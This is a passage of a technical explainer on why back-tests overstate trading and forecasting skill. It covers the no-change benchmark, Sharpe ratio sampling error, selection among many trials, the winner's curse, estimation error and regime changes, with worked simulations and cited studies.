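# Why back-tests overstate forecasting skill in financial markets, and how simulated data is used to test forecasting models

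## Back-tests, forecast skill and simulated data

In a back-test, an analyst runs a forecasting model or trading rule on past market data to see how it would have performed. Investors and fund managers use back-tests to decide where to invest, and most published claims of a profitable strategy rely on one. Performance on later data is usually worse, partly because markets change and partly because of how the analyst built and chose the model. These two causes are hard to separate using market history alone, because there is only one history and nobody knows the process that generated it. Researchers therefore also test their methods on simulated data. They specify a process with known parameters, generate artificial histories from it, and check whether a method detects patterns absent from the process or misses ones they included.

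### From past prices to a reported result

One of the most popular trading rules compares two moving averages of a price. *The Moving-Average Crossover as a Lagged Trend Filter*, a working paper from an online teaching collection, works through every step of the textbook version using 2010 to 2024 data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

The data are 3,774 daily closing prices of the fund, adjusted to include dividends. After each close, a program averages the latest 50 prices and the latest 200. The rule is to hold the fund when the 50-day average is above the 200-day average and to hold cash otherwise, without ever betting on a fall. A higher 50-day average means recent prices are high compared with those of the past nine months or so, which traders read as an upward trend.

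Next come returns. The return on day $t$ is the proportional change in price, $R_t = P_t/P_{t-1} - 1$. Write $w_t = 1$ if the averages at the close of day $t$ call for holding the fund and $w_t = 0$ if they call for cash. The strategy's own return is then

$$s_t = w_{t-1}R_t - c\,|w_t - w_{t-1}|,$$

where $c$ is the cost of switching, here 0.015%, or $1.50 on a $10,000 position. Compounding these daily figures gives the result that a reader of the back-test sees: 9.7% a year, a worst peak-to-trough loss of 33.7%, and a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk, defined below) of 0.75.

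The subscript in $w_{t-1}$ means that today's position depends only on prices up to yesterday, so the back-test cannot use prices a trader would not yet have known. Small timing assumptions like this can change a result substantially. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tested 7,846 trading rules on a century of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older US share index. The best rule earned 17.2% a year, assuming a trader could compute the signal from a closing price and still trade at that price. With every trade a day later, the best rule earned 7.8%.

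### Returns, price levels and the no-change forecast

A return of 9.7% a year is hard to judge without a comparison, especially over fifteen years in which share prices mostly rose. The working paper does not claim that its rule beats simply holding the fund. Forecast skill is the improvement over a simple benchmark. For prices, the usual benchmark is the no-change forecast, which is that tomorrow's price will equal today's, or equivalently that tomorrow's return will be zero.

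*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains why it is hard to beat a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's. If a price follows a random walk, each day adds a shock with mean zero, unrelated to anything before it. Today's price is then the best possible forecast of tomorrow's, and any model that scores better on some stretch of data got lucky. Stock prices are close to random walks. Whatever predictability they have is small next to the daily shocks, and a model has to capture it without adding more error of its own.

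A recent experiment shows how misleading the wrong measure of forecast accuracy can be. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tests forecasts of the S&P 500's next-day closing level based on prices, economic indicators and technical signals. It compares five kinds of linear regression and two kinds of recurrent neural network, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025 that were not used to fit the models. Forecasts from every model family had a correlation of about 0.997 with the actual levels.

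The no-change forecast did too. Its correlation was 0.9973, and its root-mean-square error was 53.16 index points, the typical size of a daily move. These figures imply that closing levels had a standard deviation of roughly 720 points over the period. A 53-point error is small relative to that spread, so almost any forecast that repeats yesterday's close will look very accurate. Charts mislead for a similar reason. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when a forecast line trails the price line by a day, the eye picks up the small horizontal gap between them, while the error is the vertical gap.

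Subtracting today's close from both the forecast and the outcome removes the price level they share, so any remaining correlation has to come from knowing something about the change. Each error stays the same size in index points. Dividing the change by today's close gives the return, which is what an investor earns. Returns also make different dates comparable, since a 50-point move is 1.1% of an index at 4,500 and 0.8% of one at 6,000.

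To put skill on a scale, researchers use the out-of-sample R-squared, one minus the model's squared error over the benchmark's:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $b_t$ is the benchmark's forecast, which is zero if the benchmark assumes no change. Some studies use the average past return for $b_t$ instead, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark. A score of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, 0 means they are no better than the benchmark, and a negative score means they are worse.

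The same ratio works for errors in index points. The best linear model in the experiment had an error of 54.63 points, which gives $1 - (54.63/53.16)^2$, or about −5.6%. The best neural network averaged 53.97 points over 30 training runs, or about −3%. No configuration beat the benchmark on average. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten copies of the best network and tested the difference from the no-change forecast, they got a p-value of 0.25, which is not evidence that the networks were worse, but there is no sign of skill either. The luckiest of 180 runs of the simplest recurrent network reached 52.99 points, a score of about +0.6%, and a researcher who published only that run would seem to have found forecasting skill.

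### The Sharpe ratio and its sampling error

Many trading rules, the crossover among them, issue positions and never state a forecast, so there is no forecast error to compute. The usual score for these is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Analysts quote it per year. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of excess returns per period, and there are $q$ periods in a year, then

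$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

For scale, *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) reports Sharpe ratios between 0.52 and 0.61 for three broad, passively held portfolios of US shares. The crossover's 0.75 is not quite comparable, because the working paper set the risk-free rate to zero, which raises the ratio. The factor $\sqrt q$ is correct when returns are independent from one period to the next, but Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that it does not hold in general.

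A Sharpe ratio from a back-test is an estimate from a limited record, and a noisy one. Under the same assumption of independent, normally distributed returns, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give its variance over $y$ years as approximately

$$\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}.$$

With daily data $q$ is about 252, so the second term in the numerator nearly vanishes and the standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{y}$.

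| Length of record | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | Where 95% of estimates fall if the true ratio is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.41 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| 5 years | 0.45 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 25 years | 0.20 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

Five years is an ordinary length for a back-test; *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) gives the common range as one to ten years. Yet a worthless rule tested over five years has a fair chance of matching the passive portfolios above. It takes 16 years of returns for a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 to be two standard errors from zero. Because the standard error depends on the number of years, five years of minute-by-minute prices give an estimate hardly more precise than five years of daily closes. For the US stock market as a whole, the slides *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* show an estimate of 0.64 with a standard error of 0.10,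 which takes about a century of returns to achieve.

For the crossover rule, fifteen years of data give a standard error of about 0.26. The working paper reports 0.29 because it puts an annual Sharpe ratio into the formula as though the data were fifteen yearly returns. With either figure, the rule's ratio of 0.75 is more than two standard errors above zero. That would be decent evidence if someone had proposed the rule in 2009 and tested it once, but traders arrived at the 50-day and 200-day windows by trying many pairs over generations.

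Sampling error alone makes a single rule look too good about as often as too bad. It leads back-tests to overstate skill when an analyst chooses a rule because of its score, so interpreting that score requires knowing which data the analyst had seen before choosing.

### In-sample, held-out and live results

An in-sample result comes from data that the analyst used to design, fit or choose the model. A held-out result comes from past data that the analyst set aside and did not use for any of these steps. A live result comes from data that did not exist when the analyst finalized the model. Many authors call both held-out and live results "out-of-sample", which obscures the difference between them.

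The Dow study illustrates in-sample and held-out results. From 1897 to 1996, the best rule compared the price with its five-day average and earned 17.2% a year in-sample, while holding the index earned 4.3% before dividends. Sullivan and colleagues then tested how a trader would have done by picking the best rule at the end of 1986. That was the same five-day rule, and it earned 2.8% a year over the next ten years, which is not reliably different from zero. This second figure is held-out rather than live, because the researchers were writing in 1998 and already had data for the whole decade.

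Held-out data also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, a textbook section, describes how an analyst usually checks the held-out score, adjusts a parameter and checks again, until the held-out data have become part of the fitting. Even an analyst who checks only once has lived through the period and knows roughly when markets crashed. Only live results avoid both problems, but they cover short periods, and two years of live trading leave a standard error of 0.7 on the Sharpe ratio.

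A walk-forward test gets more held-out results from a single history. For the crossover rule on the 2010–2024 data it could go as follows.

1. Choose the two window lengths that did best in 2010–2014.
2. Freeze them, trade 2015 with them, and record the returns.
3. Move forward a year, choose again with the 2015 data included, and trade 2016.
4. Continue to the end of 2024, join the ten recorded years, and compute the Sharpe ratio from those alone.

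In step 3 the analyst can keep all the earlier data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest year each time (a rolling window). A rolling window suits a market where old relationships fade. If the process behind returns stays the same, the Sharpe ratio from this kind of test converges to the true value as the record grows, according to *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios* (2025). This result applies to a single procedure fixed in advance. An analyst who runs fifty walk-forward tests with different settings and reports the best is again choosing in-sample, because they select the settings using the same results they report.

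Back-tests overstate live trading performance for four main reasons. First, when an analyst keeps the best of many trials, its result is partly due to luck. Second, fitted parameters partly reflect noise, which is called estimation error. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) shows that the share of the in-sample Sharpe ratio that survives out of sample shrinks as a model uses more signals and grows as the back-test gets longer. Third, markets go through regime changes, after which a relationship that really did hold weakens, vanishes or reverses. Fourth, a back-test can use information that nobody had on the date of the forecast, a problem known as leakage.

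### Data-generating processes

All four can be at work in the same disappointing live record, and the record itself does not come with labels. A simulation lets a researcher switch them on one at a time. It starts from a data-generating process, a rule that, with its parameters, produces a series. The random walk is the simplest example:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random shock with mean zero. A first-order autoregression adds a pull towards a long-run average $\mu$:

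$$x_t = (1-\varphi)\mu + \varphi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

With $\varphi = 1$, this is the random walk again. For $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, the expected gap from the average is multiplied by $\varphi$ at each step, so it halves in $-\ln 2/\ln\varphi$ steps. Bailey and colleagues use $\varphi = 0.995$ in one of their simulations, which gives a half-life of about 138 steps.

Now let $x_t$ be a daily return with $\mu = 0$ and $\varphi = 0.1$, so that a tenth of today's return carries over, on average, into tomorrow's. The best possible forecast is 0.1 times today's return. Suppose a model, fitted to a short stretch of this series, arrives at some other value $\hat\varphi$. A few lines of algebra give its expected out-of-sample R-squared against the no-change forecast:

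$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = \varphi^2 - (\hat\varphi - \varphi)^2.$$

The first term is the true predictability of the series, and the second is the skill lost through error in the estimated parameter. A perfect estimate scores 1%, the maximum for this series. An estimate of 0.2 scores zero, and one of 0.3 scores −3%, which is worse than using no model, even though the pattern exists and the model has its sign right.

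On a real market the analyst sees only $\hat\varphi$ and a score. A score of −3% could mean that there was no predictable pattern, that the estimate was poor, or that $\varphi$ changed after the fitting period. In a simulation the researcher knows $\varphi$ and can calculate the estimation error, $\hat\varphi - \varphi$. The researcher can also score the fitted model on another million simulated days, which nearly eliminates the sampling error found in scores from real records.

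Economists were using simulated series to test trading rules well before the recent wave of machine learning. In *Simple Technical Trading Rules and the Stochastic Properties of Stock Returns*, Brock, Lakonishok and Lebaron (1992) back-tested moving-average rules on the Dow from 1897 to 1986. They then fitted four processes to the same data, including a random walk and a first-order autoregression, and generated artificial histories from each by reshuffling the residuals. The rules' returns on the real Dow were not consistent with any of the four. This is evidence against those four processes as models of the index, but it does not show which process would fit or whether the rules would keep working after 1986.

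## Theory: choosing the best of many trials

An analyst who tests many rules on the same past data and keeps the one with the highest score will usually get a good result, even if none of the rules has any skill. How good the result looks depends on the number of rules and years of data. In the simplest case, this can be derived from the sampling error of a single Sharpe ratio.

### The expected best score

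Take a rule whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. With one year of data, its estimated Sharpe ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now test $N$ such rules whose results are independent of each other. The best score is below $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, so

$$P(\max\nolimits_N \le x) = \Phi(x)^N,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. One worthless rule has a 16% chance of scoring above 1. With ten, the chance that at least one does is 82%.

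To get the average of the best score, Bailey and colleagues use a result from extreme-value theory. For large $N$, the maximum of $N$ normal draws behaves like $\alpha + \beta G$, where $G$ follows a fixed, right-skewed distribution (the Gumbel) whose mean is Euler's constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$. Write $q_M = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/M)$ for the score that one worthless rule in $M$ exceeds on average. The location is then $\alpha = q_N$ and the scale is $\beta = q_{Ne} - q_N$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The mean is $\alpha + \gamma\beta$, or

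$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,q_N + \gamma\,q_{Ne}.$$

For ten trials the two quantiles are 1.28 and 1.79, and the weighted average is 1.57. So someone who tries ten worthless rules on one year of data should expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. (The exact figure is 1.54, since ten is not really a large $N$.)

The expected best score also has a simple upper bound, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For any $\lambda > 0$, $e^{\lambda \max}$ is no larger than the sum of $e^{\lambda x}$ over all $N$ scores, and that sum has expectation $Ne^{\lambda^2/2}$. Jensen's inequality then gives $E[\max_N] \le \ln N/\lambda + \lambda/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For ten trials the bound is 2.15, which is loose, but the derivation does not require independence, so the bound also holds when the rules resemble each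 other.

With $y$ years of data, the standard error of each Sharpe ratio shrinks to $1/\sqrt{y}$ and the expected best score shrinks with it. For 45 trials the formula gives 2.24, and dividing by $\sqrt 5$ gives 1.0 for a five-year back-test. Turning this around gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum back-test length, the number of years at which the expected best of $N$ worthless rules falls to a chosen level $S$:

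$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}.$$

| Independent trials, all worthless | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Years needed to bring it down to 1.0 | Upper bound on those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
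| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 | 18.4 |

The first few trials raise the expected best result the most. Going from one trial to ten adds about 1.6 to the expected best one-year result, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. It is easy to reach 100 trials, since a rule with seven on/off switches has 128 versions. The target level affects the length of data needed more than the number of trials does, because the calculation squares it. Bringing the expected best of 45 trials down to 0.5, roughly what a passive share portfolio earns, takes 20 years of data.

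These figures are averages, and Bailey and colleagues overstate them when they write that a researcher with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and no real skill. The chance at 45 trials is $1 - \Phi(\sqrt5)^{45}$, or about 44%. It is below one half because the distribution of the maximum has a long right tail, which pulls its mean above its median. Such a find becomes more likely than not at 55 trials and 95% likely at about 235. Some of the same researchers later softened the wording to "more than likely" in Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, and to "likely" in Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*. Both are still slightly too strong for exactly 45 trials. Because the figures are averages, a back-test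 that meets the minimum length is not necessarily safe, as the 2014 paper points out.

None of this is usable without the number of trials, $N$, which analysts rarely report. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) is an exception. It reports that 545 trials had been logged by the time its trading strategies were evaluated on 139 days of data. The best of 545 worthless trials over 139 days has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of the paper's strategies came close. This threshold is harsh because it treats all 545 trials as independent, and most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. But the exact count has a limited effect, since the threshold for 50 trials would still be about 3.1 per year.

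### The winner's score on later data

The formula describes the data used to choose the rule. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) simulated how the chosen rule performs on other data. Each run generated ten years of daily returns as pure noise, scored a number of independent rules on one stretch, picked the best, and scored it again on a separate stretch. The score is the absolute value of a t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. If returns are independent over time, the t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. The score uses the absolute value so that a rule that loses steadily also counts as a discovery, since a trader could do the opposite.

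| Trials | Mean winning score, in-sample | Mean score of the same rule, held-out | Runs in which the winner passed 1.96 in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The held-out scores of about 0.8 reflect zero skill. Noise alone produces them, because the absolute value of a standard normal draw averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The in-sample scores are higher than the formula above would give for the same number of trials because each rule can score well in either direction, so ten rules give the search 20 chances.

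A t-statistic of 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level in a single trial. The best result of 100 independent trials will almost always exceed it, even if none of the forecasting models has any skill.

In these simulations, if the analyst chooses using only the first stretch of data and looks at the second stretch once, the second score is not inflated, even after 1,000 trials. Bailey and colleagues argue that holding data out cannot make a back-test reliable, because the method does not account for the number of trials. Their objection holds once the analyst reuses the held-out data.

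### A monthly trading rule found in a random walk

The same thing that happens with independent normal draws also happens with a trading rule that somebody might sell. Bailey and colleagues took a question that they say hedge fund managers often ask, whether there is a time of the month when a trade would have made money regularly. Their rule has four settings: the business day of the month on which to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss that triggers an early exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They count 8,800 combinations of these settings.

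They then generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from a random walk and tried every combination. The best one was to buy on the 11th business day of each month, hold for four days, and sell early after a loss equal to one unit of the series' volatility. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test designed for a single trial gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. The true value was zero because the series had no calendar pattern.

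With real prices, someone would probably have come up with a reason for the 11th business day, such as salaries or fund flows. When the rule stopped working, people would naturally have assumed that other traders had found it too. Bailey and colleagues point out that the failure would need no such explanation, because there was never an effect to compete away.

A result from one random walk could be due to chance. In a follow-up, Bailey, Ger and colleagues ran a similar search 400 times with different random numbers, and half of those runs tried 55,000 combinations each. The winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample, but on zero when the rules were applied to a fresh random series.

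However, the 1.27 is well below the formula's expected best of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials over four years. It is what about 100 independent trials would give. Most of the 8,800 combinations are near-copies of each other. For example, buying on the 11th and holding for four days is largely the same trade as buying on the 11th and holding for five.

### Correlated trials and the effective number

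Two trials that make nearly the same trades offer little more chance of a lucky result than one trial does. *VST* (2026), a paper on trading-signal searches by AI agents, acknowledges this for its own search over 852 candidate portfolios. Because those portfolios were correlated, the expected maximum for 852 independent trials is only an upper bound on the best result expected from luck alone.

Nikolopoulos replaces the raw number of trials $K$ with an effective number. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between the scores of trials $i$ and $j$. Then

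$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2},$$

where the sum runs over the whole table of correlations, including each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. If the trials are independent, the sum is $K$ and the effective number is $K$. If all the trials are identical, the sum is $K^2$ and the effective number is 1. Ten trials with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair count as $100/(10 + 90\times 0.25)$, or about 3.

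This works well when the trials fall into groups of near-duplicates. In one simulation, Nikolopoulos built 500 worthless strategies from ten underlying ones. The estimated effective number of trials was 10.1, and the mean winning score was 1.90, the same as for ten independent trials.

It works much less well when the trials are similar without being copies. With 500 strategies that all have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the effective number is 2.8, which predicts a winning score of 1.34. The simulated winners averaged 2.56. To see why, write each strategy's score as a shared piece of luck plus its own:

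$$Z_k = \sqrt{0.6}\,F + \sqrt{0.4}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Searching across strategies does little to $F$, which is the same for every strategy, but it still selects the best of 500 independent values of $\varepsilon_k$. That best value averages about 3.04 and contributes $\sqrt{0.4}\times 3.04 \approx 1.92$. The shared part adds roughly $\sqrt{0.6}\times 0.80 \approx 0.62$, because the search can benefit from $F$ whether it is positive or negative. The total is 2.54, very close to the simulated figure. The effective number does not capture this because it summarises how much the strategies have in common on average, while the maximum depends on how they differ.

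Tuning a machine-learning model is this kind of search. Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on returns that were pure noise. The effective number of independent trials was only 2.9, and three independent trials would give a winning score of about 1.3. But the actual winners averaged 2.56, about what 50 independent trials would give, and 88% of them passed the 1.96 threshold in-sample. On held-out data, they averaged 0.79, which is again the noise level.

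Turning forecasts into trades can make the problem worse. In another simulation, 1,000 forecasts had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and trading on them directly gave a mean winning score of 1.82. When the strategies traded only on forecasts more than two units from zero, the winning score rose to 2.63. Similar forecasts can still cross the threshold on different days, which leads to rather different sets of trades.

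In practice, the raw count of trials gives a benchmark that is too high, and the effective number of trials can give one that is far too low. When a search covers similar but distinct settings, simulating the search on noise is safer than relying on either number.

### When some of the rules have real skill

The discussion so far has assumed that every rule is worthless, which simplifies the reasoning but is probably not the usual case. Bailey and colleagues suspect that strategies with market-beating back-tests typically combine some valid insight with overfitting. Selecting the best of many trials exaggerates the performance of these strategies too, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

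Suppose true Sharpe ratios vary across the rules with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and that each back-test adds independent noise with standard deviation $s = 1/\sqrt{y}$. If both are normal, the measured scores have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$, and the best of $N$ has an expected score of $\sigma E[\max_N]$. On average, the share of that score which is real is

$$h^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

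The remaining $(1-h^2)\,\sigma E[\max_N]$ is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this expression for AI systems that choose among proposed changes to themselves, and the same algebra applies to trading rules.

Suppose an analyst back-tests 100 independent rules on five years of data, with $\tau = 0.3$. The best back-test has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.36, while the expected true Sharpe ratio of the chosen rule is 0.42. Selection still helps, since the average rule in this example has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the back-test overstates the chosen rule's Sharpe ratio by a factor of more than three.

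The chosen rule is also usually not the best of the 100. The best one would have a true Sharpe ratio of about 0.76. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates two gaps that are easy to confuse. The first is the estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, which here is 0.94. The second is the estimate minus the true value of the best option, which here is 0.60. An investor about to buy the chosen strategy needs the first gap, because it measures how much the estimate overstates that strategy's true Sharpe ratio.

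Subtracting the score that the best of 100 worthless rules would get by luck alone over-corrects the estimate. Over five years that score is 1.13, and subtracting it leaves 0.23, about half of the real 0.42. The result is too low because some of the winning rule's lead came from skill, and the subtraction treats all of it as luck. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* found the same over-correction in simulations with normally distributed skill.

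Selection can inflate back-test results even when an analyst tests only one rule. Suppose the rule's true Sharpe ratio is one standard error below zero, about −0.45 with five years of data, and the analyst reports it only if the back-test is positive. The back-test is positive 16% of the time. In those cases it overstates the true Sharpe ratio by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the mean reported ratio is about +0.24 even though the rule loses money.

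*MadEvolve* (2026) shows how the winner's curse can appear in market data. In this system, a large language model repeatedly rewrites the code of a Bitcoin trading strategy, and a program keeps the versions that do best on 2024 prices. Runs typically tested about 1,000 candidates. In the most ambitious run, which changed both the forecasts and the trading logic, the chosen version had a Sharpe ratio of 8.85 in 2024, against 4.81 for the original strategy. On held-out data from January to October 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 5.65, against 3.82 for the original.

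The improvement over the original therefore shrank from 4.04 to 1.83, so the search appears to have found a real improvement within this simulated trading setup. Comparing 8.85 directly with 5.65 would overstate the effect of selection, because the original strategy also fell by about 1, and nobody had picked it from a thousand candidates on 2024 data. Market changes are a likely reason for that part of the drop. The absolute values mean little because the simulator filled orders against one-minute prices pooled from several exchanges.

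### Whether optimising makes later results negative

The theory above implies that a worthless rule chosen for its back-test will have a true Sharpe ratio of zero afterwards. Bailey and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that "under memory effects" overfitting leads to negative expected returns on later data. In the body of the paper they go further and call good back-test performance "an indicator of negative future results" when advisers do not control for overfitting. If that were generally true, investors could profit by betting against optimised strategies.

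Bailey and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, they generated paths of cumulative profit from random walks with no trend, each 1,000 steps long, and cut each path in half. The paths with the best first halves did no better than the others in their second halves, averaging zero profit. In the second simulation, they subtracted each path's average step from every step. This made each path end where it began, so the paths that gained the most in the first half lost the most in the second.

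Re-centring a path subtracts its overall average step from every step, so the average in the second half becomes exactly minus the average in the first. Suppose a path gains an average of 0.05 per step in its first half and 0.01 in its second. The overall average is 0.03, and subtracting it leaves +0.02 and −0.02. The subtraction alone has turned a path that made money in both halves into one that loses money in the second. It also uses data from the second half to alter the first, whereas in a real market later returns don't change a trader's earlier results.

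Their second simulation avoids this step but has a similar feature. It models a strategy's cumulative profit, not its profit on each step, as a first-order autoregression with $\varphi = 0.995$. This process pulls whatever a strategy has earned so far back towards zero. Over the 500 steps of the second half, the expected loss is $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or 92%, of the profit accumulated in the first half. The strategy selected for having the largest profit therefore also has the largest expected loss.

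The mathematics is right, but the assumptions already contain the conclusion. "Memory" alone does not produce it. If the returns themselves follow an autoregression with a positive coefficient, a good final day raises the expected return for the next day, so past success is a mildly good sign.

The claim applies to real markets only where a strategy's performance tends to reverse. Bailey and colleagues list reasons why it might, including crowded trades, bursting bubbles and economic cycles. These are plausible for particular strategies, but a simulation that assumes reversal cannot show how common it is. Losses after a good back-test do not show that a reversal took place either, because a worthless rule still incurs trading costs. At the moving-average example's cost of 0.015% per switch, a rule that changes position every day loses nearly 4% a year to these costs.

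## Theory: estimation error and changing markets

A back-test can overstate a model's skill even when the analyst chose the model in advance and tested no others. Estimation error makes the in-sample score too high and the later score too low, and a regime change lowers the later score further.

### The cost of estimating parameters

Suppose returns have mean zero and variance 1, so that the benchmark forecast is zero, and follow $r_t = x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t$, where $x_t$ holds $p$ predictors that the analyst knows before the return arrives. Let $R$ be the true R-squared, the share of the variance that the predictors explain with the correct coefficients, so the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $1-R$. The analyst fits the $p$ coefficients by least squares to $T$ observations.

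With $p$ free coefficients, the regression can match the noise exactly in $p$ of the $T$ independent directions in which the sample can vary. On average this removes $p(1-R)$ from a total squared noise of $T(1-R)$, so the in-sample score is

$$E[R^2_{\text{in}}] \approx 1-(1-R)\left(1-\frac pT\right) = R + (1-R)\frac pT.$$

The noise that the regression matched is now part of its coefficients. Their covariance matrix is $(1-R)(X'X)^{-1}$, where $X$ stacks the predictors for all $T$ dates. For a new observation $x$ from the same distribution, $x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ averages about $p/T$. The forecast therefore adds an error with variance $(1-R)p/T$ to the noise that nobody could have predicted:

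$$E[R^2_{\text{OOS}}] \approx 1-(1-R)\left(1+\frac pT\right) = R - (1-R)\frac pT.$$

With a true R-squared of 1%, ten predictors and 240 months of data, the in-sample score is about +5.1% and the out-of-sample score about −3.1%. The no-change forecast is more accurate even though the predictors are useful and the market has not changed. This regression would need 990 months of data, or 82 years, for its expected out-of-sample score to reach zero. A regression with a single predictor that explained the same 1% would need only 99 months.

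For methods that penalise large coefficients, a count of the coefficients exaggerates the flexibility of the fit. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use a measure due to the statistician Bradley Efron, the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\text{EDF} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t \text{Cov}(r_t,\hat r_t),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\hat r_t$ the fitted value. To see why the covariance matters, take a fresh return $r_t^*$ with the same predictor values as $r_t$. It has the same distribution as $r_t$ but played no part in the fit. Expanding the squares gives

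$$E(r_t^*-\hat r_t)^2 - E(r_t-\hat r_t)^2 = 2\,\text{Cov}(r_t,\hat r_t),$$

so the average gap between later and in-sample error is $2\sigma^2\,\text{EDF}/T$. For least squares without an intercept, the effective degrees of freedom equal $p$, which gives the same gap as the two formulas above. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $z$ times the sum of squared coefficients. In a direction where the predictors have variance $d^2$, the penalty shrinks the fit by the factor $d^2/(d^2+z)$, and the sum of these factors replaces $p$. A regression with thousands of coefficients and a heavy penalty can have only two or three effective degrees of freedom.

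### A slope that falls to zero

Now take one predictor and a return, each with mean zero and variance 1. For 15 years the slope is 0.2, so the predictor explains 4% of the variance. Then the slope falls to zero and stays there. An analyst fits a regression to 20 years of data, the last five of which come after the change. The fitted slope is the average over the sample,

$$\frac{15\times 0.2 + 5\times 0}{20} = 0.15.$$

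The in-sample R-squared is $0.15^2$, or +2.25%. On later data, the forecasts still have a variance of 0.0225 but no relationship to returns, so their squared error is 1.0225, compared with 1 for the benchmark, and the R-squared is −2.25%.

With 240 monthly observations, estimation error would raise the first figure and lower the second by about 0.4 points each, so most of the drop between them comes from the change in the slope. Refitting on all available data corrects the estimated slope slowly. Fifteen years after the change, the estimate is still 0.1 and the forecasts still score −1%. Forecasts do worse when the slope reverses than when it disappears. If it had gone from 0.2 to −0.2, the 20-year fit would give 0.1 and later forecasts would score −5%.

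### Breaks, regimes, drift and decay

In this example, the predictor behaves as before and only its link to returns changes. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) calls this posterior drift, to distinguish it from a change in the predictors' own distribution. The link can change in several ways, and the way it changes determines which past data is useful.

| Kind of change | Example | Past data that help |
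|---|---|---|
| Abrupt break | The slope falls from 0.2 to zero in one month | Mostly data since the break |
| Recurring regimes | The slope is 0.2 in expansions and −0.2 in recessions | Earlier periods of the same regime, however old |
| Gradual drift | The slope falls by 0.001 each month | Recent data |
| Decay from trading | The slope shrinks as traders act on the pattern | Data from after the trading began |

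Recurring regimes can hide a relationship completely. If the two regimes in the table each covered half of the history, a regression on the full history would give a slope near zero, even though the predictor explains 4% of the variance in each regime.

Forecasts can also become less accurate because people trade on them. Traders who expect a price to rise next month buy now, so some of the rise happens early and less is left for next month. *Algometrics* (2026) adds that models trained on similar data may trade in the same direction without any agreement between their owners. A back-test on old prices leaves out these effects because nobody was trading on the model when those prices formed. Researchers can measure the decay using published predictors, because their publication dates are known.

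### Choosing the fitting window

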